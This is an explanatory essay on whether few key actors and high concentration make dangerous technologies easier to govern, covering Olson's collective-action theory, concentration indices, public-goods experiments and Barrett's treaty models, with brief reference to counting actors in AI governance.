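# The number and concentration of key actors as a predictor of governance success

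## What counts as a key actor, and how concentration is measured

People who work on arms control, environmental treaties and, more recently, artificial intelligence often say that a dangerous technology is easier to govern while only a few states or firms control it. This idea affects choices such as whether to negotiate among a few powers or with everyone, and how urgently to act before more actors learn to make the technology.

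A *regime* is the set of rules, institutions and practices by which states or firms govern a technology or a shared resource. It can include treaties, export licences, inspections and unwritten understandings. A *key actor* is a state, firm or plant whose cooperation or refusal changes whether the regime achieves its aim. *Concentration* is the share of the relevant output or capability that the largest actors hold. The claim is that a regime is more likely to succeed when it has few key actors and concentration is high.

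The number of key actors and the concentration of power among them are separate predictors, and one can change without the other. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that with no government above them, states find it harder to cooperate as the number of significant players rises. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, discussed the "theory of hegemonic stability", which holds that strong regimes develop when one dominant state holds most of the power and tend to collapse when power fragments. A hundred tiny new states would not change that theory's prediction as long as the dominant state stayed dominant. Keohane objected that the theory fails to explain why regimes change later than the distribution of power does. If the lag is long, a regime's health today may depend more on past concentration than on present concentration.

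Oye gives three reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups, and most later versions of the argument reuse them. First, bargaining becomes harder as numbers grow. In the Cuban missile crisis two governments had to find a common interest, whereas in 1914 the powers first had to work out who mattered and what each of them wanted. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, misreads what others are doing, or is too weak at home to carry out its own policy. Third, punishment is harder to target. Tit-for-tat (copying the other side's last move) works well between two players because retaliation falls only on the offender, but in a larger group it can also hurt players who kept their word, and so spread the defection it was meant to stop.

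These arguments are only loosely illustrated, because 1914 and 1962 differed in many ways besides the number of governments. Oye also thought that regimes could ease the problem. CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet Union, kept an agreed list of prohibited goods, so members did not have to quarrel over exports that were not on it. Shrinking the group instead makes a deal more likely to hold, but the deal usually yields less, and it may harm the states outside it enough that they try to undermine it.

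### Four outcomes

A regime can succeed in at least four senses:

- the actors reach an agreement;
- the agreement demands much of them;
- they obey it;
- the harm falls.

Small numbers might help with any one of these and do nothing for the rest.

Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) surveyed the field in *The Study of International Regimes* and accepted that regimes with many actors are harder to create, but added that researchers knew little about how the number of actors affects what regimes do once they exist. Signed agreements are also a poor measure of cooperation. Levy and colleagues used the term "dead letter regimes" for written rules around which the parties' expectations never converge, such as the many truces in Bosnia. They also recognised tacit regimes, in which states follow informal rules, as they did under the balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe.

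How much an agreement demands is a separate matter. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined a treaty's *depth* as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show the danger of ignoring depth, they described a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few wrong notes in either place and concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, as governments do when they choose treaties they can comfortably keep.

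Downs and colleagues also modeled two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. With their numbers, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The model has only two players, the fewest a treaty can have, so having few parties does not guarantee a deep treaty.

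States can comply with a treaty that barely changes their behavior. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) gave the example of the international whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas had little effect. Evidence also emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so actual compliance was lower than reported. Raustiala made a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibits many states from building nuclear weapons they were not building anyway.

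A fall in the harm also doesn't prove that a regime caused it. Raustiala noted that when the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution dropped, which brought them into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to implement. To judge a regime's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared two projects that tried to do so. In one, experts rated each regime on a scale from the estimated no-regime outcome to the best outcome the parties could have reached jointly. In the other, regimes attained their goals more often than they solved the problems behind them. The compilers of the second project also concluded that the shallowness of treaties could not explain the patterns of compliance in their data, which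 is some reason not to rely too heavily on Downs and colleagues.

### Choosing the unit

A technology can have two leading states, ten firms and a thousand plants. All three counts are correct, so a writer can make the technology look governable or ungovernable by choosing which one to report.

The number of key actors in artificial intelligence depends heavily on who is counted. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and finds that their number is "large and growing". This is one of five conditions it cites to conclude that coordination on AI is structurally harder than it was for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) identifies the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. Counting the companies that train the most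 capable models would give a third number.

The long list in *The Tragedy of Productivity* is flawed because it adds together different kinds of actors. A university cannot ratify a treaty as a nation can, and an open-source community may have no premises to inspect. The comparison with older weapons also needs to use the same unit on both sides. The Soviet Union was a single party to the Biological Weapons Convention if the unit is states. But its secret programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people across many research and production sites between 1973 and 1991, according to Wasil and colleagues, and it came to light only through defectors. Biological weapons would not have looked like a small-number problem in a count of laboratories.

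It seems better to choose what to count based on how the governance is meant to work. If the obstacle is ratification, the relevant unit is the state. If the plan is to ration a product at its source, the unit is the firm that makes it, and if inspectors have to catch cheating, it is the plant. Several counts can matter for the same agreement. The START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, for example, had two parties, but inspectors had to visit many separate sites.

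Treating a state as one actor also hides what goes on inside it. Oye observed that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapons system even when the cancellation is in return for a rival's concession. A bargain between two governments can therefore fail because of people who took no part in negotiating it.

Decision rules also affect which actors count as key. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 178 member states when Wasil and colleagues wrote. Its Board of Governors had 35 seats, 13 of which went to states with advanced nuclear technology. The founders of an institution can give some states more weight in this way without changing how many belong. But if changing the rules requires consensus, every member is a key actor for that decision, even if it owns little or none of the technology.

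### Measuring concentration

Once the unit is fixed, there are several ways to say how concentrated an industry or a capability is. The simplest is to count the actors. Another is to add up the shares of the four largest. Competition authorities also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all the actors:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first actor's share of the total, written as a fraction, and so on down to the last of n actors. A monopoly scores 1, and an industry of very many tiny firms scores close to 0. Authorities often write shares as percentages, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. With shares written as fractions, the HHI is the chance that two units of output picked at random were made by the same producer.

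Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the *effective number* of actors, meaning the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. Political scientists use the same calculation to count the parties in a parliament while giving little weight to very small ones.

A negotiator can find out how many actors have to agree by ranking them from largest to smallest and adding their shares until the total reaches whatever the regime must cover. Nothing above gives this number directly. Naím's *Minilateralism*, a 2009 article in *Foreign Policy*, turned this method into advice to bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put this "magic number" at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters then produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions.

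His figures for other problems show how much judgement goes into such a number. For nuclear proliferation he chose 21 countries, enough to include the recognised and de facto nuclear states and several other interested powers, but not based on a share of any total. He also did not show that 75 percent of emissions would be enough. He expected uninvited countries to call the method undemocratic, and proposed letting them join later on the founders' terms.

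The measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose ten firms each make 10 percent of a chemical, while in a second industry one firm makes half the output and ten others make 5 percent each.

| Measure | Ten firms with 10% each | One firm with 50%, ten with 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 10 | 11 |
| Share of the four largest | 40% | 65% |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Effective number | 10 | about 3.6 |
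| Fewest firms that make 50% of output | 5 | 1 |
| Fewest firms that make 80% | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest firms that make 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Fewest firms that make all of it | 10 | 11 |

The HHI is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 for the first industry and 0.50² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275 for the second. A rule that has to cover 80 percent of output needs eight firms in the first industry and seven in the second. At 90 percent, both need nine, and a complete ban needs ten in the first and eleven in the second. A regulator who relied on the second industry's effective number, which is below four, might expect an easy negotiation and underestimate how many firms it has to include.

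This happens because the HHI squares each firm's share. In the second industry, the large firm accounts for about 91 percent of the HHI, and the ten small firms account for only about 9 percent, even though they make half of the chemical. That weighting may be sensible for studying monopoly prices, but it understates the small firms' part in a pollution problem, since half of the pollutant comes from them.

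So the threshold matters as much as the index. Oye contrasted a trade concession, which a government can offer to a single partner, with a strategic embargo, which one defecting supplier can defeat by selling the critical technology to the target. The bottom row of the table applies to the embargo.

### How numbers could matter

Four more terms describe how outcomes can worsen, or occasionally improve, as the number of actors changes. *Free riding* is benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Finus (2004), writing on environmental agreements, applied the term both to countries that stay out of a treaty and to members that break it. *Leakage* is the shift of a restricted activity to actors outside the agreement, as when a factory closes in a member state and its customers buy from a non-member. A free rider may carry on as before, whereas with leakage outsiders do more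 because members do less. A group that made 80 percent of output when it signed may therefore soon make a smaller share.

A *chokepoint* is a stage of production that few actors control and that others cannot quickly replace. Market shares alone do not reveal chokepoints, because a firm with 5% of an industry's sales may be the only maker of a part that everyone needs. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before, and it gradually weakens chokepoints.

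With these terms, the general claim breaks down into more particular ones, which need not stand or fall together:

- A small group may be likelier to provide a shared good, as the economist Mancur Olson argued, because each member gets more of the benefit.
- Free riders may be easier to deter when a treaty has few parties, since each departure then does visible damage.
- Governments may be able to control a product through its makers if there are few of them, as there were for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
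- Monitoring should get harder as the number of sites grows, even if the number of states stays the same.
- Two rivals may find it easier to balance their arsenals than three.
- Suppliers may be able to hold back new entrants for as long as all the suppliers cooperate.
- A commons, meaning a resource open to many users, may suffer as more of them arrive.
- A few powerful actors may be able to block rules altogether.

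The features that are supposed to help a small group agree on restraint, such as easy coordination and a large stake for each member, could equally help it block restraint. Where decisions need consensus, a single actor can block them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, sets common lists of arms and sensitive technologies whose export its members agree to control, and all members must consent to any change. Since its invasion of Ukraine, Russia has used its membership to impede updates to those lists, Wasil and colleagues report, and other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. They cannot easily remove Russia, because the arrangement has no formal procedure for expelling a member.

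## Providing a shared good: when small groups do better

Much of the case for small numbers rests on the economics of collective goods. A *collective good* is a benefit that a group cannot withhold from any member once somebody has paid for it, such as the defence of a border or clean air over a valley. Each member wants the good but would rather somebody else paid for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) asked when a self-interested member would pay for it anyway.

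### When one member will pay

Write V for the value of the good to the whole group, C for its total cost, and F for the fraction of V that goes to a particular member. That member gains F × V, so it does better to buy the good alone than to go without if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C / V.

If the good is worth 100 to the group and costs 15, any member who gets more than 15 percent of the benefit has a reason to provide it alone, even without a treaty.

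The member decides how much to buy by similar reasoning. A member that collects a fifth of the group's gain stops buying when its last dollar brings the group five dollars, because only one of the five comes back to it. It will pass up spending that would bring the group three dollars for every dollar, even though all the members would gain by splitting the bill. Olson therefore expected even small groups to buy too little, and to fall further short as the largest member's share shrank.

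Members with smaller shares have even less reason to pay. Once the largest member has bought the amount it wants, the others already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could explain why large countries bear disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The large member can threaten to cut its spending, but the threat is hard to believe because it would suffer most from the cut. Olson conceded in a note that his simple version overstates the effect, because a member that has spent heavily has less money left and grows more careful with it, while the free riders are better off and may want to buy a little more.

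Olson sorted groups into three types:

- A *privileged* group has at least one member that gains enough to pay the whole cost alone.
- An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough that the others notice when one of them stops paying.
- In a *latent* group nobody notices, so nobody reacts.

Olson presumed that a privileged group would get its shared good. An intermediate group might or might not, and would need at least some tacit coordination. A latent group would not get the good unless somebody coerced its members or offered them *selective incentives*, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. Some trade unions, for example, make membership a condition of employment.

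Olson, like Oye after him, held that organising and bargaining become harder as numbers grow. As evidence that small groups act more effectively, he cited a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is weak support, because the bank's secretary explained that the bank kept committees small when it wanted action. The figures may therefore reflect how a manager assigns work more than how independent parties behave.

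Some goods also make bargaining hard in a small group. An outsider who enjoys clean air without paying for it takes nothing away from those who paid. But when firms hold back output to raise a price, every extra sale by an outsider is one the others lose. Olson concluded that such a scheme usually needs all the firms in the market, which lets each of them hold out for a larger share of the profit. The strategic embargoes that Oye described have the same problem. Even with only three suppliers, each is indispensable and can demand something in return for its consent.

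Olson was more hopeful about small groups in his later article *Collective action* (2008), in a dictionary of economics. When an industry has two large firms, each can see what the other does, and both have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint outcome. This incentive weakens as the group grows and disappears once it is large enough. He added that the bargaining usually takes quite some time, which matters if a technology is spreading while the parties talk.

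### The k-group

If no member will contribute alone, a few may still gain by contributing together. The economist Thomas Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who benefit from cooperating even if everyone else free rides, and the political scientist Russell Hardin included the idea in his account of collective action. A *k-group* is a subgroup of that size, and a group is privileged when k equals one.

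Suppose again that the good is worth 100 in total and costs 15, and that the members share the gain equally.

| Members | Gain to each | Smallest subgroup that gains by paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With a hundred members, fifteen payers would only break even, so it takes sixteen to gain. The k-group hardly changes as a fraction of the membership (20, 20 and 16 percent), but the number of parties that must reach a deal rises from one to sixteen. The sixteen have a combined net gain of 1, so if they spend more than that on organising, the deal is no longer worth making. They could recruit more payers to spread the cost, but each recruit would have to give up a free ride.

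In the group of ten, neither payer can quit without losing the good, because the other would then be paying 15 for a gain of 10 and would stop too. Both therefore have a reason to continue, but this doesn't settle which two of the ten should pay, and the other eight gain 10 each without paying. The economist Scott Barrett uses treaty models to study how many countries would stay in an agreement on such terms.

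The effective number of actors can understate how many parties a deal needs, but it can also overstate it. Suppose one member of a group of a hundred receives 20 of a total gain of 100, and the other 99 share the remaining 80 equally. The effective number of members is about 21.5, so the group looks about twice as fragmented as a group of ten equal members. Yet its largest member will provide the good alone, which none of the ten equals would do. For a good of this kind, the shares of the largest few members matter more than either the actual or the effective number of members.

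Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, used this reasoning to challenge the theory of hegemonic stability in his 1985 article *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory*. In Olson's terms, a dominant state is the lone provider in a privileged group. Snidal argued that when such a state declines, a few of the largest states can form a k-group and keep providing the good. Decline can even improve cooperation, because middle-sized states that used to free ride see that the good now depends on them.

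Suppose a dominant state received 40 of the 100 and paid the 15 alone. Its share then falls to 14, two rivals rise to 14 each, and many small states divide the remaining 58. No state will now pay the whole cost, but any two of the three large ones gain 28 between them and can pay 7.50 each. However, each of the three would rather be the one that doesn't pay, a problem the dominant state never had. A few states can therefore replace a hegemon, which refutes the claim that regimes must have one, but whether they will depends on the bargaining.

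### When the good is not used up by sharing

In the table, each member's gain falls from 20 to 1 because a fixed total is divided among more people. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) objected that most collective goods do not work this way. A bridge, for example, costs the same however many people cross it, a property economists call *jointness of supply*.

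If each member gains 20 regardless of how many others there are, and the cost stays at 15, any one member would do better to pay the whole cost than to go without, whether the group has five members or a hundred. If each gains only 10, two members can share the cost and still come out ahead in a group of ten or a hundred, so the size of the k-group no longer depends on the size of the whole group.

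Olson had noticed this possibility but dismissed it in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial". He added that a large group with a lone provider would still get far less of the good than would be best for it, because the provider ignores everyone else's benefit. The objection does not refute this second point, but a regime may need only a modest amount of the good to work.

Oliver and Marwell also argued that a larger group is more likely to contain somebody unusually rich or unusually keen. In one of their examples, a computer centre can join an international network if one of its users pays the whole fee, and one user in a hundred is willing and able to do so. About 10 percent of centres with 10 users would then join, about 60 percent of those with 100, and nearly all of those with 1,000. A bigger group may also need fewer contributors, which is the paradox in their title. In another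 example, users pool money for a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If a few are much more generous than the rest, it takes 15 people in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000.

The calculation assumes that each person gives a fixed amount, whatever others do. This leaves out much of the free riding Olson worried about, because a state may well give less when it learns that a neighbour has given. The calculation also treats new members as random draws from a large population, which is more realistic for computer users than for states. Expanding a negotiation from the 20 most powerful states to all states adds many small states but no great powers, so it does not make an exceptionally large contributor more likely.

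A regime's benefits can also be joint when its costs are not. Oliver and Marwell pointed out that the cost of cleaning up pollution rises roughly in proportion to the number of polluters, whereas the cost of campaigning for a clean-up law does not. By the same logic, a hundred more countries that could build a dangerous technology would make a regime restraining it harder to sustain, since each would have to be persuaded or watched, but a hundred more that merely benefit from the restraint need not.

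### When contributing gets steadily more expensive

Olson's argument also depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a member contributes more. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modeled rival groups that compete for a prize, as lobbies do. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Part of the prize is public to the winners, like a rule they all wanted, and part is private, like money they must divide. Members of a larger group each expect less of the private part, so each contributes less effort. How quickly effort becomes more burdensome determines whether the group's greater numbers make up for this.

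If each member's cost rises with the square of its effort, halving its prize halves its effort. To a first approximation, ignoring rivals' reactions, a group that doubles in size then puts in the same total effort as before, even when the prize is entirely private. If cost rises with the cube of effort, halving the prize cuts each member's effort by only about 29 percent, and the doubled group puts in about 41 percent more in total.

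Esteban and Ray stated the condition in terms of an elasticity, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort itself rises by 1 percent. For a squared cost it equals 1. Enlarging a group raises its chance of winning, or at least does not lower it, if

public share of the prize ≥ 1 − elasticity,

where the public share is the part of one member's reward that it does not have to divide with the others. (If the elasticity varies with effort, its lowest value goes into the formula.) With an elasticity of 0.5, at least half of the reward must be public. Above 1, the larger group is always likelier to win. Its members may still be worse off, because each member's expected payoff falls with group size when the prize is wholly private.

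Many kinds of contribution seem likely to have steeply rising costs. Esteban and Ray gave the example of time, which becomes more precious as a person gives up more of the day. States may be similar, if their first concessions are easy and later ones touch vital interests. But the model assumes that group members have identical tastes and no costs of organising, and that groups compete for a prize only one can win. It therefore fits a coalition trying to get a rule past its opponents better than it fits a group of rivals trying to restrain themselves.

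### Tests in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of group size with a game. In each of ten rounds, every player divides some money between a private account, which the player keeps, and a group account. Each dollar in the group account pays every member of the group a fixed fraction of a dollar, called the *marginal per capita return* (MPCR), no matter who contributed it. With an MPCR of 0.30, a player who contributes one dollar gets back 30 cents, while a group of ten receives three dollars in total. A purely selfish player contributes nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

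Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 such experiments with 1,908 subjects in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Their laboratories could not seat a hundred people, so in 77 of the experiments students logged on over several days for each round and earned up to three extra points on a course grade. The other ten each took place in a single session and paid cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as having contributed nothing. Even so, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10. A later paper, *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, reports that the larger groups did better at a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.30, but size made no significant difference at 0.75.

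This is good evidence against the idea that numbers alone discourage people, but poor evidence against Olson's main case, because a constant MPCR builds jointness of supply into the game. At an MPCR of 0.30, a contributed dollar brings $1.20 to a group of four and $30 to a group of a hundred. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), which reports an earlier experiment with groups of 4 and 10, found that larger groups did worse when greater size lowered each member's return, but found no significant effect of size when the return was held constant.

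In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested large groups with very low returns. They linked laboratories at four German universities so up to 100 students could play at once for cash. Each player had 1.20 euros to divide in each of ten rounds. Eight groups played each version. The table shows contributions as a percentage of what players had.

| Group size | MPCR | Return to the whole group per euro | Contributors needed to break even | First round | Last round | All rounds |
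|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | €2.00 | 4 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | €1.20 | 50 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | €2.40 | 25 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | €2.00 | 50 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | €4.00 | 25 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

The fourth column is the laboratory version of the k-group, except that its members need only break even.

Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong to expect almost nothing from large groups whose members each make a negligible difference. Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 contributed nearly as much as groups of eight. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight groups of each size, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap. Contributions also fell over time in every version, and by the last round the large groups were contributing less than 8 percent. Such a decline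 would be worrying in a regime that had to last for decades.

One comparison in the same figures is more favourable to Olson. In both the groups of eight and the groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02, each euro contributed returned two euros in total, so only the number of people sharing the return differed. The groups of eight contributed 26.9 percent on average and the groups of 100 contributed 13.4 percent, a statistically significant difference.

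Weimann and colleagues proposed that people contribute more when the advantage of mutual cooperation is easy to see. They measured this advantage as the MPCR minus 1/N, where N is the group size and 1/N is the return at which everyone would just break even if all cooperated. They report that further experiments with groups of 20 to 60 supported the idea. If it is right, publicising what everyone would gain from an agreement could partly make up for a group's large size.

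So Olson's claim holds in a narrower form. Larger groups tend to do worse when growth dilutes each member's return or adds to the costs of organising, but there is no general reason to expect this otherwise. The effect may even change direction as a group grows. In a model by Wang and Zudenkova (2014), where members interact repeatedly and are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute, an extra member strengthens cooperation in a relatively small group and weakens it in a relatively large one.

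It is uncertain how far these results apply to states. They do not come entirely from students. *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* (Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, 2016) reports an internet version of the game with 1,110 people from the general population, in which groups of 100 were about 10 percent more efficient than groups of 10. But these were individuals playing for small sums. In the German experiments, players saw only their group's average contribution, so they could not tell who had contributed little. Governments usually know whom they are dealing with and can bargain for years, which should help them cooperate. But a student with 1.20 euros at stake can more easily trust others than a government that might lose a war. The percentages in the table therefore do not indicate how much states would contribute. The differences between versions of the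 game are probably more informative, since they show what happens when only group size or the returns change.

The experiments also leave out privileged groups, the case in which Olson was most confident of success. The MPCR is set below 1 so that no player can gain by contributing alone, and in the German experiments all the players had equal stakes. The experiments therefore cannot test a world in which one or two states are large enough to pay for a shared good by themselves.

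## Deterring free riders: how many parties a treaty can hold

No authority above states can make them join a treaty or keep to it. A treaty that requires costly action therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that no party gains by leaving or breaking. The two payers in the earlier group of ten had such an agreement, because the good disappeared if either stopped paying. In a larger treaty the benefit usually survives one departure, so the other members have to threaten to withdraw it if a member leaves.

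Countries can punish a free rider by suspending their own cooperation. If one country goes back to polluting a shared sea, the others can do the same until it relents. But they swim and fish in that sea too, so they also harm themselves. When ninety-nine countries have to give up a worthwhile agreement to punish one, they may all prefer to forgive it and keep cooperating, and a country that expects this has little to fear from cheating.

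### Barrett's model

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, turned this problem into a formula for the largest number of countries that can all cooperate. He imagined N identical countries, each of which either cooperates or defects. When z of them cooperate, the payoffs are:

- bz for a country that defects;
- −c + dz for a country that cooperates.

Here c is the cost of cooperating, and each cooperating country adds b to a defector's payoff and d to a cooperator's. Barrett assumed that d is at least as large as b. He also restricted the values to make the game a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

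The countries play the game repeatedly and value the future almost as much as the present. Suppose they agree that if any country defects, all of them will defect forever. Once the others have stopped cooperating, no country gains by cooperating alone, so the threat looks credible for any number of countries. Barrett objected that governments can talk to each other, and that after a defection they would all gain by dropping the punishment and starting again. He therefore required that the punishers, as a group, never prefer to renegotiate.

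A milder rule called Getting Even can satisfy this requirement. A country that has defected for one period must cooperate for one period while all the others defect, and then everybody cooperates again. During the punishment only the offender cooperates, so each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgave it at once, all N countries would cooperate and each would get −c + dN. They will go through with the punishment only if

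b ≥ −c + dN, which is the same as N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The payoff from punishing is b regardless of the number of countries, while the payoff from forgiving rises by d with each additional country. Barrett gave three examples.

| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

Under the formula, the number of countries above which a treaty fails depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the top row, even three countries are too many. The payoffs in the middle row satisfy Barrett's conditions only if there are six or seven countries, but a treaty can then hold at most four, so full cooperation is impossible. With the payoffs in the bottom row, a treaty could have held every state in the world in 1984, when there were about 150.

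Two countries can always cooperate fully in this model, because (b + c)/d is greater than 2 for any payoffs that meet Barrett's conditions. This result is the clearest support in his work for treating two-party deals as special. It depends on his assumptions that governments are very patient and that they choose between full cooperation and none. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, which also had two states, even permanent retaliation could not protect the deepest cuts.

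Barrett showed that having only some members punish an offender does not make larger treaties possible, even though it would do less damage than having all of them punish. The members that kept cooperating would lose the benefit of the punishers' cooperation, so they would want to forgive the offender. Letting the punishers compensate them does not raise the limit either.

### Joining and complying

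States can also free ride by never signing. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes had argued that states generally comply with treaties out of respect for international law, and that sanctions matter little. Barrett assumed they were right about compliance to see how much it would change. In a second version of his model, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose what is best for them as a group and always comply, while each non-signatory chooses for itself and always defects.

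He applied this to five countries with b = d = 3 and c = 4. A single signatory would lose 1 by cooperating, so it wouldn't cooperate. Two signatories get −4 + 3 × 2 = 2 each, and the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get −4 + 3 × 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 it gets by staying out. A signatory that left would get nothing, because the remaining signatory would then stop cooperating. So two countries sign and three free ride. Their payoffs total 22, compared with 55 if all five cooperated.

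International law obliges states to keep the treaties they sign but lets them choose whether to sign, so the agreement in this example falls short even though nobody breaks a promise. For Barrett, a treaty that solves this problem needs little further enforcement. A cheating member can do no more harm than if it behaved as though it had left, so any threat that keeps members from leaving also keeps them from cheating.

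If the five countries decide one after another, the first three stay out and the last two sign. The first three know that the last two will find it worthwhile to cooperate without them. A government that waits for others to show their commitment first may therefore end up carrying the burden.

### Large treaties and small gains

In this version, the treaty stops growing when the number of signatories reaches the smallest whole number greater than c/d, which is the size of the k-group from the previous section. The remaining countries can then enjoy the benefits without joining.

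The total gain from full cooperation, N(−c + dN), falls as c rises and grows as d rises, whereas the number of signatories grows with c and falls with d. Barrett concluded that a treaty can hold all the world's countries only if they have little to gain from it. The next table shows the results of his formulas for 200 countries, with b = d = 1.

| Cost of cooperating (c) | Total gain if all 200 cooperate | Countries that sign | Total gain with those signatories |
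|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38,000 | 11 | 2,090 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 149 | 10,200 | 150 | 7,650 |
| 199 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When cooperating costs only 10, eleven countries find it worthwhile by themselves, and the other 189 stay out. When it costs 199, the treaty collapses if a single country stays out, so all 200 sign, but each gains only 1. The treaty that about half the countries sign does the most good of the four, but its 101 members gain just 1 each, and nearly all of the benefit goes to countries that stayed out.

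A small k-group thus makes partial cooperation easier to get and full cooperation harder. Falling short of full cooperation would matter a great deal for a technology that a single outsider could use to do catastrophic harm, but not much for a problem like pollution, where half the effort may bring half the benefit.

Barrett used the same reasoning to explain why almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out CFCs. The benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. The treaty therefore added relatively little for them, although it still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to states that had not signed.

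### How much depends on the assumptions

Barrett (1994) had already reached this pessimistic conclusion with another model in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which found that treaties can do little to improve on what countries would do anyway when many of them share a resource. One criticism of this line of work was that its equations allowed negative emissions. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, ruled these out and found that the main results still held. Their revision addresses a mathematical flaw, but other assumptions matter more for when the conclusion applies.

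The model assumes that members can punish an outsider only by withdrawing their own cooperation. If they can also refuse to trade with it, they may be able to hurt it badly at a lower cost to themselves. Barrett thought the threat of trade restrictions was what deterred free riding on the Montreal Protocol. The model also has no side payments, so members cannot pay a reluctant country to join. Trade restrictions and side payments can both make a treaty larger than the formula allows, if members are willing to bear the cost.

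The formula also applies only to a prisoners' dilemma over a benefit that nobody can withhold from outsiders. Some agreements instead solve a coordination problem. If countries want to use the same radio frequency for distress calls, each prefers the standard that the others have adopted, so no one has to punish anybody. Such an agreement becomes more attractive as more countries join.

Finally, the model assumes that all countries are the same size and want the same things. Countries with dangerous technologies have rarely been so evenly matched, so the theory needs to be extended to unequal countries.

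### When one state leads

In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) modeled a group with one dominant state. This leader picks which states should contribute to a shared good and sets the same level of effort for all of them, though a large state produces more with that effort than a small one. If a member defects, the others stop contributing for several periods.

A small state's contribution adds little to the good it enjoys, so it will drop out if the leader asks for much. The leader can therefore ask for a lot from a few large states, or for less from a wider group. To see which it would choose, Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds, holding the combined size of the other states constant while making the leader larger. They compared worlds of 18 mostly small states with worlds of 10 states whose sizes were spread more evenly.

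| | 18 states, mostly small | 10 states, more evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Effort demanded by the smallest leader | 1.80 | 5.04 |
| Effort demanded by the largest leader | 2.86 | 7.40 |
| Share of other states' combined size that joins the smallest leader | 44% | 62% |
| Share that joins the largest leader | 32% | 54% |

In both kinds of world, a more dominant leader builds a smaller and more demanding coalition. So as its leading state declines, a regime may gain members while each commits to less.

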